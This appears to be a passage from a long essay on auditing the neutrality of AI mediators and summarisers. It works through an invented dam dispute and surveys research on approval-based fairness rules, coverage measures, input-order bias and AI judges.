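Suppose 12 of the 45 farmers want to keep the dam mainly because they believe removing it would empty their wells, and the hydrology report shows that the wells would be fine. A summary that mentions this finding would change 12 minds, so training a mediator for zero persuasion rewards leaving it out. If a neighbour has already told five of these farmers about the report, and the training measures change from their original opinions, the mediator scores best by talking those five out of what they have learned. Stray compares this to a known problem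 in robotics, where a robot that loses points for any change in its surroundings will also resist changes that other people make.

Requiring the mediator to have no *net* effect doesn't solve the problem. If 12 farmers moved towards removal after reading the report, the mediator would have to move 12 other people towards keeping the dam, and it might be unable to do so honestly, given the facts. This is also a strong objection to neutrality of effect, at least if the baseline is what people believed before the mediation.

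Whether opinions shifted therefore doesn't show whether there was tilt. We also need to know why people changed their minds, which is easier to judge when the reason was a fact about wells than when a conservationist was moved by an account of what the river means to the ten. Stray and colleagues admit that no standard of fair persuasion is both widely accepted and universally applicable. They propose instead to ask people on every side whether they approve of the text, and to look for the highest approval that all sides reach together, which Stray calls maximum equal approval.

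Opinion shifts are still worth measuring because they show an auditor where to look. Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, tested whether bias in its statements was related to changes in participants' beliefs and reported no statistical relationship.

### The bias towards agreement

A drafting system could treat every party alike and still be built to favor agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that building in this preference is a political choice, and that the Habermas Machine makes agreement necessary where it should only be possible. Its procedure can't end with a finding that the parties' positions are irreconcilable, since producing no group statement counts as failure. Palomo Hernández points out that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". He wanted people to be open to agreement when they argued, and expected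 every result to remain open to challenge.

At the dam, some people would gain more from an agreement than others. The council could stop arguing and act. Parties whose demands come in degrees could also do well. The farmers could be promised 80% of their water, for example, but there is no similar partial offer for people who hold the river sacred. The ten might be better off with a record showing that they never agreed, which they could use in court or at the next election. If the mediator announces Keep as the valley's common position, the ten lose the argument and also appear to have consented.

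A mediator that works towards a deal can breach neutrality of aim. It doesn't usually favour any party's view, but it opposes the view of a party that wants no deal.

Palomo Hernández also objects that participants write and rank statements alone, without arguing with one another, and that collective actors have no role in the process. A group of ten can't outvote 45 farmers, but it might persuade the households in a conversation or find an environmental organisation to back it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism of small citizens' panels, arguing that they appeal to an attractive but implausible idea that we can "scrub power relations from democracy".

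One of the designers' replies is that participants didn't seem to feel pushed by the machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report that participants rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and in surveys afterwards almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. But these participants had less to lose than the ten, because nobody was going to carry out the winning statement.

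Common ground also does not have to mean a shared opinion. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a statement could read "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and stress that people can reject whatever the system proposes. This is the best reply, but it describes what such a system could do, whereas participants in the 2024 experiments ended by choosing between two statements the machine had written.

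The designers can also change the counting rule to give minorities more weight. The statements revised after participants wrote their critiques already gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. Extra weight helps a minority that wants to shape the agreement, but it doesn't help one that wants no agreement.

An obvious remedy is to put "no agreement" on the ballot. Suppose the residents rank it as follows, with their other preferences unchanged:

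| Residents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 farmers | Keep | No agreement | Slow | Fast |
| 30 conservationists | Slow | Fast | No agreement | Keep |
| 15 from households on cheap power | Fast | Keep | No agreement | Slow |
| 10 from the Indigenous community | Fast | Slow | No agreement | Keep |

Keep beats "no agreement" by 60 to 40 and still wins under the Schulze method, so adding that option doesn't help the ten. A stricter rule would let the mediator publish a joint statement only if every group preferred it to no agreement. None of the three texts would pass. The conservationists and the ten would block Keep, the farmers and the households would block Slow, and the farmers would block Fast. The mediator would then have to report what the groups disagree about, which would describe the valley accurately. But the dam would stay up in the meantime, so the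 stricter rule replaces a bias towards agreement with a bias towards the status quo.

No rule avoids both, so the organisers have to choose one and explain why. They should also decide in advance that describing a disagreement well counts as a success. Otherwise a developer who trains and evaluates the system on endorsement alone will bring back the bias that the ballot was meant to remove.

### How an AI mediator differs from a human one

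An auditor can give an AI mediator the same opinions in a different order or with different labels, run it a hundred times with no memory of earlier runs, and count how often the output changes. An auditor can't test a human mediator this way, because the mediator would remember the first session. These tests partly make up for what nobody can know about an AI mediator's aims. For example, they can show that it softens a demand only when the label reads "farmer", without the auditor knowing its aims.

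The organiser must keep the same version of the model, its settings and a full record of the inputs so that the auditor can rerun it. Reruns are also less informative about live discussions. If the chair interrupted a resident, the auditor can find out what else the chair might have written, but not how the conversation would have continued.

A model also has no career, but its maker may want the council to renew its contract or want a high rate of agreement to advertise. Palomo Hernández suspects Google of a broader interest, since research on socially useful AI is good publicity and could weaken the demand for regulation. Palomo Hernández also notes that the designers' sample questions for debate included horoscopes but not, for example, the regulation of big technology companies. This shows that Google has an interest, but at most suggests that the interest affected the design. The article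 also relies on published descriptions of the machine because Google hasn't released it. Still, a human mediator would have to disclose an interest like that of Google.

### What is attainable

The table below rates each definition for the three tasks. "Yes" means that an AI mediator can meet the definition closely enough for an auditor to confirm it. "In part" means that it can meet only some of the definition, or can meet it only under the condition given. These ratings are judgements, and better tools could change some of them.

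| Definition | Summarising | Drafting | Live chairing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediators** | | | | |
| No conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes | It depends on contracts and disclosure, though few suppliers would qualify in a dispute about AI companies |
| Impartiality (no favouritism) | Yes, within a tolerance | In part | In part | Auditors can rerun a summary and correct it; a draft also depends on predicted preferences, and a chair can't take back an interruption |
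| Equidistance (help for weaker speakers) | In part | In part | In part | The system must notice who needs help, and may read non-standard English less accurately |
| Neutrality about the outcome (Stulberg) | Yes | In part | In part | A summary needn't propose anything; a drafting system writes the options, so the parties must be free to refuse them all; a chair's recaps can anchor the group |
| **Philosophers** | | | | |
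| Neutrality of aim | Yes | In part | Yes | Instructions can rule out favouring a party, but a system that must produce agreement works against anyone who wants none |
| Neutrality of justification | In part | In part | In part | People can defend a written rule, such as a counting method or a time limit, but can't read a language model's reasons for its wording |
| Neutrality of effect | No | No | No | Nobody agrees on the baseline, and equalising effects could mean hiding facts that help one side |
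| Neutrality of treatment | Yes | In part | In part | Auditors can count space, turns and follow-up questions once someone defines fair shares, but a single winning text can't accommodate every view equally, and equal speaking time doesn't suit every speaker |
| **Broadcasting regulators** | | | | |
| Due impartiality | Yes | In part | In part | Someone must first decide what weight each view is due; a joint text may need a note of dissent, and a chair can restore balance later only if people are still listening |

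## Deciding who counts and what an even result would be

An auditor can't call a result tilted without a benchmark, which is a description of an even result. The organisers should write the benchmark down before anyone sees the mediator's output, because someone who picks one afterwards can usually find one that the output passes. To write it, the organisers have to decide who is a party, how to divide the parties into groups, how much each group counts, and which claims to check instead of balancing.

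### Who is a party

Tessler and colleagues cite Habermas's principle of full inclusion, which forbids leaving out anyone "capable of making a relevant contribution". In practice, organisers decide who hears about the process. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 conversations on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on short statements and can add their own. Each organiser wrote the opening statements, set the policy for accepting new ones and controlled the invitations. People who were never invited don't appear in the voting data, so an auditor has to look for them elsewhere, for example in a list of downstream water users.

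A text also can't include every view that somebody holds. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes including those held by a significant number of people. To set that number, Stray and colleagues suggest that if there are n people and the text has room for k positions, it must represent every group of at least n/k people with similar views, regardless of the merit of those views.

With 100 residents and room for four positions in the text, a group at the dam needs 25 members to be guaranteed a place. The farmers and the conservationists qualify, but the households and the ten don't. The ten qualify only if the text has room for ten positions. Even then, if the organisers invite 50 residents from downstream, as Susskind would want, the threshold rises from 10 to 15 and the ten lose their guarantee. Size therefore can't be the only criterion for including a group. The organisers could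 also admit a group because of what it stands to lose, and name the ten as a party regardless of their number.

Some absent parties, such as future generations, can't answer a survey, so they have no approval rate. An auditor can only check whether the text mentions how the decision would affect them.

### Groups set in advance or found in the votes

Organisers can name the groups beforehand or let software find them. On Remesh, another online platform, organisers usually name the groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. Polis uses software to find groups from participants' votes. Few participants vote on every statement, so Polis replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, as *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains. It then reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the variation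 as possible, and clusters participants who are close together on the map.

Clustering can reveal a group nobody had thought of, such as farmers who would accept removal in return for new canals. But the software partly determines the number of groups, since Polis reports between two and five. Gelauff also found that the groups Polis exports can't be reproduced from the votes alone, partly because the software builds each grouping on the previous one. He advises organisers to run their own analysis after the conversation closes. Some people may also end up far from the centre of their own cluster, which could easily happen to ten people among 100.

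The grouping matters because both platforms use it to score statements. Remesh uses the lowest approval rate in any group, while Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says that multiplying lets one small group keep a statement from scoring high if its members are united against it. It also warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

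In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise both platforms for relying on a single division. They instead treat every comment as a possible division, measure how well a statement does among the people who agreed with that comment and among those who didn't, and average over all comments. On one of their two measures, a statement scores higher the more its supporters disagree with one another about everything else.

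In the dam case, it would make sense to name the four groups in advance, since everyone knows what each has at stake, and to use clustering only to check whether any group is divided.

### How much each group counts

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines two standards for summaries. Under "ratio fairness", or proportional share, the summary has the same mix of views as the source. Under "equal fairness", or equal share, every group gets the same amount. In a 100-word summary of the dam dispute, proportional share would give 45 words to the farmers, 30 to the conservationists, 15 to the households and 10 to the ten. Equal share would give each group 25. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces equal representation to the moral idea that society should redress undeserved inequalities, and suggests proportional representation where the groups' contributions differ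 greatly in size.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives an example against giving opposing views equal space. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, equal space can badly mislead readers about how common each view is. The paper's own standard would give the nine 90% of the words, which would be right if length were the only clue to a group's size. But a mediator can state the size directly, as in "45 of the 100 residents", and then give each view the space it takes to explain.

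Weights also matter when an auditor adds up approval. If the four groups count equally, each of the ten has 4.5 times the influence of a farmer. Others object that formal equality between a strong side and a weak one preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often the smaller one, so equal weight already helps it. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about who has the power. The first reply fits the ten, but it would not fit a dispute between a whole town and a mining company with three directors, because the smaller side there is the stronger one.

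### Which claims to check

Stray planned to test value questions, factual questions with a well-established answer, and policy questions that mix the two. The study that followed covered only policy questions that depend on values. Stray and colleagues expect a rule based on approval to encourage accuracy too, because each side would object to misleading claims by the other. They leave this for later research.

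It could easily fail in the dam case. If most farmers wrongly believe that removing the dam would empty their wells, and nobody else knows much about wells, a statement that repeats the mistake gains approval from farmers without losing any from others. To avoid this and false balance, an auditor should check the factual claims first and compare approval only among the texts that pass. The organisers should also agree on sources in advance, since Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to read them.

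### Three statements and four benchmarks

Suppose the mediator has drafted three new statements, all factually sound, and a survey has asked the residents whether they approve of each. These are the invented results:

| Statement | 45 farmers | 30 conservationists | 15 from households on cheap power | 10 from the Indigenous community | Total, weighted by size | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
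| A | 90% | 85% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 60% | 60% | 63.75% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor can't use proportional share or equal share to choose between these statements, because approval rates don't measure how much space each group got. Those two benchmarks suit summaries and speaking time. For a group statement, the auditor needs a benchmark based on how people respond to it.

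One option is to choose whichever has the highest total approval. For A, the total is 0.45 × 90 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 80%, so A wins easily, although 80% of the smallest group reject it. A also wins if the groups count equally, with an average of 68.75%, compared with 62.5% for B and 50% for C. Under both methods, approval in three groups makes up for rejection in the fourth.

Maximum equal approval is meant to prevent that. In 2025, Stray gave it two conditions: as many people as possible on each side should say that the text fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Here the two conditions conflict. Only C gets exactly the same percentage in every group, but B's approval is 10 to 15 percentage points higher than C's in all four, so insisting on strict equality would leave every group less satisfied. Stray also describes the standard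 more briefly as the highest approval that all sides reach together. B wins by that description, with at least 60% approval in every group.

The formal definition that Stray and colleagues published in 2026 first limits the choice to the Pareto frontier, the set of texts for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering another's. It then selects the text with the smallest imbalance. For two sides with approval rates s₁ and s₂, the imbalance can be the difference |s₁ − s₂| or a measure based on their ratio. Alternatively, the rule can maximise the lower of the two rates. C is not on the frontier, because B has higher approval in every group. A and B are both on it, and the gap between the highest and lowest group is 70 points for A and 5 for B, so the rule selects B.

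In theory the two conditions need not conflict. Stray and colleagues argue that a text can be varied in endless small ways, each of which shifts approval slightly. With two sides, the frontier should then be a continuous line that crosses the line of equal approval at one point. But an auditor has approval rates only for the texts that people have rated. A developer whose best result is B should have the mediator write more drafts before concluding that 60% is the most all four groups can reach.

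Compared with A, B gains four approvals among the ten and loses about 20 among the other 90 residents. If the council wants to know what most people support, A is the better answer, and the council could publish it as a majority statement with a note about who rejects it. But A fails as a group statement because most of the ten reject it.

The verdict also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose clustering software finds only two groups, one combining the farmers and the households and the other combining the conservationists and the ten. Approval of A is then 87.5% in one group and 68.75% in the other, while approval of B is 63.75% in both. A now has higher approval than B in both groups, so B is no longer on the frontier and maximum equal approval selects A. The eight people who reject A still reject it, but they now belong to a group of 40 in which most people approve.

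### The trial of Stray's test

Stray and colleagues designed their survey of AI answers to test maximum equal approval. For each of 20 issues, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. They collected eight answers to each question: the default answers of five models, one answer arguing for each side, and a balanced answer presenting both sides. Participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

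The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won on maximum equal approval for 12. No other type of answer won more than three. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

Grok's default answers, with their almost equal averages, were a real example of statement C. They were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. For the rest, some other answer did better with one side and at least as well with the other. An auditor who looked only for equal scores would have rated Grok highly.

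On average, people rated a balanced answer only about six points lower, out of 100, than an answer that argued their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 points for conservatives on abortion, because some people disapproved of including the other side at all. When the researchers asked whether the answer was fair instead of whether people approved of it, the balanced answer scored at most two points lower on average.

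An auditor can therefore ask people whether a summary is fair, but should ask whether they approve of a group statement, because one of the ten could think the statement describes her view fairly and still refuse to sign it.

These results are encouraging, but the balanced answer's average of just under 0.70 falls short of "agree", which counted as 0.75, with "neither agree nor disagree" at 0.5. The study also assumed two sides per issue, and the ratings had no consequences, so it doesn't show how the test would work among four groups who have to live with the result.

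### Guarantees that depend on size

Another approach is to publish several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a process that turns many written opinions into a slate of k statements, added one at a time. A language model predicts how much each person would agree with a statement and writes new statements to suit particular groups of people.

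Roughly, the guarantee is that a large enough group with shared views gets a statement of its own. In the exact version, each person is matched to one statement on the slate, with equal numbers for each. If any group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at a certain level or higher, at least one of them must be matched to a statement they rate at that level or higher. The proof assumes that the language model's predictions and statements are perfect. Boehmer and colleagues later extended the guarantee to imperfect models and to slates with a limit on total length.

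Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion, using the opinions of 100 Americans to produce five statements. They then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. But with five statements, the guarantee covers only groups of 20 or more. The ten at the dam would need ten statements, so whoever chooses the number of statements decides whether the guarantee covers them.

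A slate is a good benchmark for a summary, but it can't show what the valley might jointly accept. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies a size-based guarantee to a single statement. A group can block a statement if the group's share of the population, plus the share of possible statements that all its members prefer to that one, exceeds 100%. The statements that no group can block form the "proportional veto core".

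In the earlier election between Keep, Slow and Fast, the Schulze method chose Keep. The 40 residents who rank Keep last all prefer the other two texts, which are 67% of the options. Since 40 + 67 = 107, which is more than 100, they can block Keep. The 45 farmers can also block Fast (45 + 67 = 112). Only the 15 households rank Slow last, and 15 + 67 = 82 isn't enough to block it. The 60 residents who prefer Keep to Slow can't block Slow either, because they agree on only one better option (60 + 33 = 93). Slow is therefore the only text in the core.

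Chooi and colleagues consider the Schulze method too majoritarian for finding common ground, and they see a danger in its insensitivity to the number of near-identical texts. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under the Schulze method. Under the veto core, even a small minority could block it, because they prefer almost every other statement.

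But this rule would protect the ten less than maximum equal approval would. Acting alone, they could block a statement only if they all preferred more than 90% of the possible texts to it. The rule also depends on what the model tends to write. If it hardly ever writes that the river is sacred, nearly all the possible texts will leave that out, and the ten can block only the worst of them.

### Splitting, withholding and abhorrent views

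People can game each benchmark. Suppose the farmers register as two groups, grain growers and dairy farmers, with identical opinions. Under equal share, they get 40 words out of 100 instead of 25. Under the Polis score, B beats A by 0.152 to 0.122 before the split. Splitting the farmers multiplies A's score by another 0.90 and B's by another 0.65, so A wins by 0.110 to 0.099.

Judging by the worst-off group avoids this problem, since two identical groups have the same approval rate as one. But it creates another, because five farmers who like A and reject both B and C could form their own group. The lowest approval for B and C would then be zero, and A would win with 20%. The organisers should therefore fix the groups before the mediator drafts anything, and accept a new one only if it has a distinct stake in the dispute. Splitting a group gains its members nothing under total approval or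 the veto core, because their combined share stays the same.

People can also withhold approval from a text they could accept. If enough farmers do this to push approval of both B and C below 20% among farmers, A again has the highest approval in its worst-off group. Tessler and colleagues warn that systems which compare the strength of people's preferences may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings leave less room for exaggeration, but people can still rank strategically. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies several rules for blocking a proposal, assumes that voters are truthful and leaves open what happens if they aren't.

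One safeguard against strategic ratings is to survey similar people whose answers decide nothing, such as farmers in another valley. If local farmers rate B far lower than those farmers do, the auditor has reason to ask why. The gap doesn't prove that the local farmers are rating strategically, since they also have more to lose. Tests on live groups are needed to find out how far to trust the parties' ratings.

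The hardest case is a view that most people find abhorrent. Suppose 12 residents want to bar the ten from voting on the dam. That is enough people for their view to qualify for inclusion in a text with room for ten positions. Stray and colleagues would generally include such a view, except in extreme cases such as incitement to violence. They argue that an idea with that much support is no longer fringe and that factions shut out of democracy tend to attack it.

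It seems right to include the view in a summary, because the council should know that 12 residents hold it and the mediator can report this without endorsing it. But if the auditor also counted the 12 as a group when comparing approval rates, they could block any group statement that assumes the ten have a vote. Patten's limit on neutral treatment is a good reason not to count them this way, because their view is hostile to other people's self-determination. Checking for that hostility is a safer test than asking whether the majority is disgusted. Ninety residents might be outraged that ten people refuse every offer of money, but that refusal doesn't take away anyone else's vote.

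## Checking summaries and group statements against what people said

Once a benchmark has been written down, an auditor can test a mediator's text before anyone votes on it, because the record contains both the parties' submissions and the text. The auditor splits the submissions into separate claims, looks for each claim in the text, works out how much of each group's case was included, and compares the result with the benchmark. The auditor then checks the wording, looks for anything in the text that nobody said, and reruns the mediator with the submissions in a different order.

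### Splitting submissions into claims

Suppose one of the ten writes that the river is sacred, that the reservoir drowned a ceremonial site, that nobody consulted the community before building the dam, and that no payment could make up for it. The auditor should list these four claims before reading the mediator's output, because a claim missing from a fluent summary is easy to overlook.

One person can do this for 100 residents but needs a language model's help for 10,000, and different models sort the same texts differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 1,260 public comments about what food shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the US food-aid programme. All four classified comments as supporting or opposing the rule with 93% to 96% accuracy on average. But when they named each comment's main argument in their own words, GPT-5.4 produced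 an average of 237 different themes and Mistral Medium 137. Giving the models a list of 17 categories written by experts removed the deepest disagreements, though Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed them without resolving them.

This affects the audit's coverage figures. One model may count "nobody consulted us" as a separate claim, while another groups it under "the river is sacred". The ten would then have made four claims or three, and a summary that mentions only the sacred river would cover 25% or 33% of them. Najera and colleagues suggest having people read the comments that models disagree on. When a human annotator did this for 40 comments, the revised labels often contained a framing that none of the models had offered. At the dam, each group could also check the list of its own claims.

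Extra test residents invented by a model would hardly show an auditor whether the mediator passes on something like the loss of a ceremonial site. *DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones. Only 0.8% of the claims in the AI-written comments came from personal experience, and about 60% were about procedure, compared with 16% in the human comments.

### Words and coverage

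Suppose the mediator writes a 200-word summary that gives the four groups 100, 70, 28 and 2 words. If the organisers chose proportional share as the benchmark, the group of ten should get 10% of the words, or 20. It got 2, so its ratio of actual to expected words is 0.10, where 1 means exactly its share. The table adds invented figures for claims.

| Group | Words | Expected words | Ratio | Claims made | Claims included | Coverage |
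|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 100 | 90 | 1.11 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Conservationists | 70 | 60 | 1.17 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Households | 28 | 30 | 0.93 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| The ten | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The two words are "cultural concerns", at the end of a list of objections to the dam, and they match none of the four claims. Here the word count and the coverage point the same way. But a developer who was told to fix the ratio could add this sentence:

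> A small group also insists that the river has some cultural importance, although the council has offered it generous compensation.

If it replaces the two words and the rest of the summary shrinks to make room, the ten now have 20 words and a perfect ratio of 1.00. Their coverage is still zero. The same number of words could have covered half of their claims:

> Ten residents from the Indigenous community hold the river sacred and say that no payment could justify keeping the dam.

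Word counts are also unreliable when a sentence belongs to two groups, as in "farmers and households both rely on the reservoir", or when one group's case takes longer to explain. Coverage favors longer texts because they contain more claims and so produce more matches. *DOCKET* therefore treats length as a possible confounder, and an auditor should compare only summaries of about the same length.

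The auditor must also decide whether to count each distinct claim once or every time someone makes it. Suppose all ten people say the river is sacred, eight say no payment could make up for the dam, three mention the ceremonial site and one mentions the lack of consultation. The better sentence covers two of the four distinct claims (50%) but 18 of the 22 mentions (82%). Counting mentions fits proportional share, because if everyone makes about the same number of points, covering the same percentage of each group's mentions gives each group space in proportion to its size. Counting distinct claims gives a point that only one person made as much weight as any other, but it also gives more weight to groups that split their case into many small arguments.

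A summary can cover every group equally and still leave out opinions within a group. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes research on whether summaries represent social groups fairly from newer research on whether they cover the range of opinions. A summary might include 75% of what the farmers said and still omit the view of the few who would accept removal in return for new canals. An auditor should therefore compute coverage both by group and by opinion.

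### Attribution, wording and invented claims

Software that scores how similar two texts are can't replace matching them claim by claim. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, show why with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. They scored several summaries with BERTScore, a common measure that compares the meanings of the words in two texts. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 and one that left Ringo out scored 0.71, while a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62.

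To fix this, they have a separate language model reconstruct each speaker's argument from the summary alone. They then compare each reconstruction with the original speech. With this method, the paraphrase scored 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the swapped opinions and 0.51 for the missing speaker. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 real speakers and judged 96% accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues used the method on 2,000 summaries of 50 European Parliament debates, written by five models. The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted more of what the other parties had said, rather than distorting it. The comparison adjusted for speaking order, but real speeches from different parties differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the models favoured the left. The summaries were also less faithful to speakers of less widely used languages,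 even when the models worked from the official English translations. Some of the loss may have happened in translation, which could also affect the dam case, where some of the ten speak through an interpreter.

A person has to check the wording. In the bad 20-word sentence above, "a small group" doesn't identify who holds the view, "some" weakens it, and "insists" makes it sound unreasonable. One such sentence proves little, so the auditor should collect the verbs and hedges the mediator uses for each group over many runs, and note how often it states each group's claims as fact. If the farmers "explain" in 18 of 20 summaries and the ten "insist" in 15, the difference is repeatable and needs a justification.

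To find invented claims, the auditor splits the output into claims and looks for the source of each one. The second half of the bad sentence has no source, because nobody in the valley has offered the ten any compensation. That half would also do the most damage, because it makes the ten look greedy or stubborn to a councillor who knows nothing else about them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish invented claims from omissions, and an auditor should too, because the two need different corrections.

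### Shuffling the inputs

The order in which a mediator receives submissions shouldn't affect its summary. Ma (2025) tested this in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* with 120 news articles on abortion, arranged in 40 sets of three. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. The summary was closer in meaning to an article when that article came first, whatever its stance, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. Whether an article came second or third made no difference.

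The effect is small and comes from one model on one topic. It was significant on only one of Ma's three measures, with no reliable difference in shared wording or factual consistency. But the design is easy to copy and varies only the order.

The effect may be more serious when the input arrives in blocks. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) examined summaries of social media posts by speakers of different dialects. When all the posts in one dialect came first, the summaries clearly favoured that group. The gap between groups was smallest when the posts were mixed. The summaries' quality scores were about the same either way, so ordinary quality control would have missed the problem.

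At the dam, the four groups can come in 24 different orders, and each group comes first in six of them. Suppose the auditor runs all 24 and finds these invented averages:

| Group | Coverage when first (6 runs) | Coverage otherwise (18 runs) | Average of all 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 80% | 70% | 72.5% |
| The ten | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Both groups gain from coming first, and the ten gain much more. But order explains only part of their problem, because even a balanced rotation leaves them at 20%. The auditor should report both findings, since shuffling the inputs would fix only the order effect.

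Shuffling also makes summaries fair only on average, and the valley gets just one. Changing how the mediator works would be better. Cunningham and colleagues also found order effects in summaries of European Parliament debates. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, and two small models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, often left out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. GPT-5 showed much smaller order effects. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect. It helped to have the model summarise each speech separately, combine the positions, issues, arguments and proposals, and then write the final text.

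*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) had more success with instructions. Its prompts had models reason about how many people hold each opinion, which made opinion summaries fairer, especially with larger models. Giving the model an intermediate task that requires it to look at every submission seems to help more than asking it to be fair. An auditor can also inspect the intermediate results.

### DeliberationBank

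The largest test of AI summaries of public opinion so far is DeliberationBank, a dataset built with 7,500 Americans (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*). The first 3,000 people wrote opinions on ten questions, 300 on each. Five questions were open, such as how AI had changed their lives, and five offered two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees.

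Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and 4,500 other people judged them, six to a summary. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four scales and compared it with another one. The scales were:

- representativeness, or how far the summary reflected the judge's own perspective;
- informativeness;
- neutrality, meaning a balanced and unbiased view of the issue;
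- policy approval, or whether the judge would approve of policymakers using the summary.

Zhu and colleagues used most of these judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries of 10 to 300 opinions written by 18 language models. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-5 Mini first and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B last. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, but not beyond that.

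To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented people who said yes less well than those who said no. The gap reached 0.08 on Donald Trump's tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not the people who gave them thought so. The models represented these opinions less well too, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. This gap averaged 0.036 across all ten questions, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

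One point on the original five-point rating corresponds to 0.125 on this scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about two thirds of a point and 0.036 is a little under a third. The bias is modest, but it appeared in all 18 models, and the best and worst differ by only 0.07. Switching to a better model would therefore not reliably help a minority.

The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority described using AI as a judgement-free place to talk about trauma, but many others wrote similar things about support. Someone else made a very rare argument, that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, but didn't feel unusual. The ten at the dam would probably count as a minority in both senses.

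The minority gaps call for caution because they come from DeliberationJudge's scores, not from asking the minority participants themselves. If DeliberationJudge is worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, scoring error could explain some of the gap. It would be good to repeat the test with those participants doing the rating.

The 18 models' neutrality scores were within about 0.02 of one another, while their scores on the other three scales differed by 0.05 to 0.1. Readers can notice slanted language in a summary, but they can't notice a missing view unless they know somebody held it. Asking whether a summary seems neutral is therefore a poor way to find omissions, and an auditor who asks this should also ask each group whether the summary includes its view.

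Zhu and colleagues warn in their abstract that input order can cause bias, but in their appendix they tested whether two models represented opinions better when they came early or late in a list of 500 or 1,000, and found no consistent pattern. This doesn't contradict the study of dialects, where the input was one whole group after another rather than a long list of individual comments. The safest reading is that order effects depend on the model and on how the organiser arranges the input, so each system needs its own test.

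### AI judges as auditors

Paying people to grade thousands of summaries is expensive, so developers often ask another language model to do it. Zhu and colleagues gave several models the same instructions as the human judges. The correlation between the models' judgments and people's was below 0.4 on every rating scale (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and the smallest models did worst.

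DeliberationJudge, which was trained on human ratings, did better, with an average correlation of about 0.48, against roughly 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A correlation of 0.48 still accounts for only about 23% of the variation in people's ratings, though some of the rest is surely disagreement among the people themselves, which no judge could predict. DeliberationJudge was better at ranking the five models that people had also rated. Its ranking on informativeness matched theirs, but on representativeness, the scale that matters most to a minority, the rank correlation was 0.60. Five models are too few for either result to be strong evidence.

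Newer models' judgments may match people's more closely, and an auditor can check this by having a model and people judge the same sample of summaries. The kind of question also matters. Cunningham and colleagues got accurate results when they asked a model to find what a text attributed to one speaker, which anyone can check against the text. Asking for a neutrality score out of five leaves the definition of neutrality to the model, and an auditor who relies on the score adopts that definition without seeing it.

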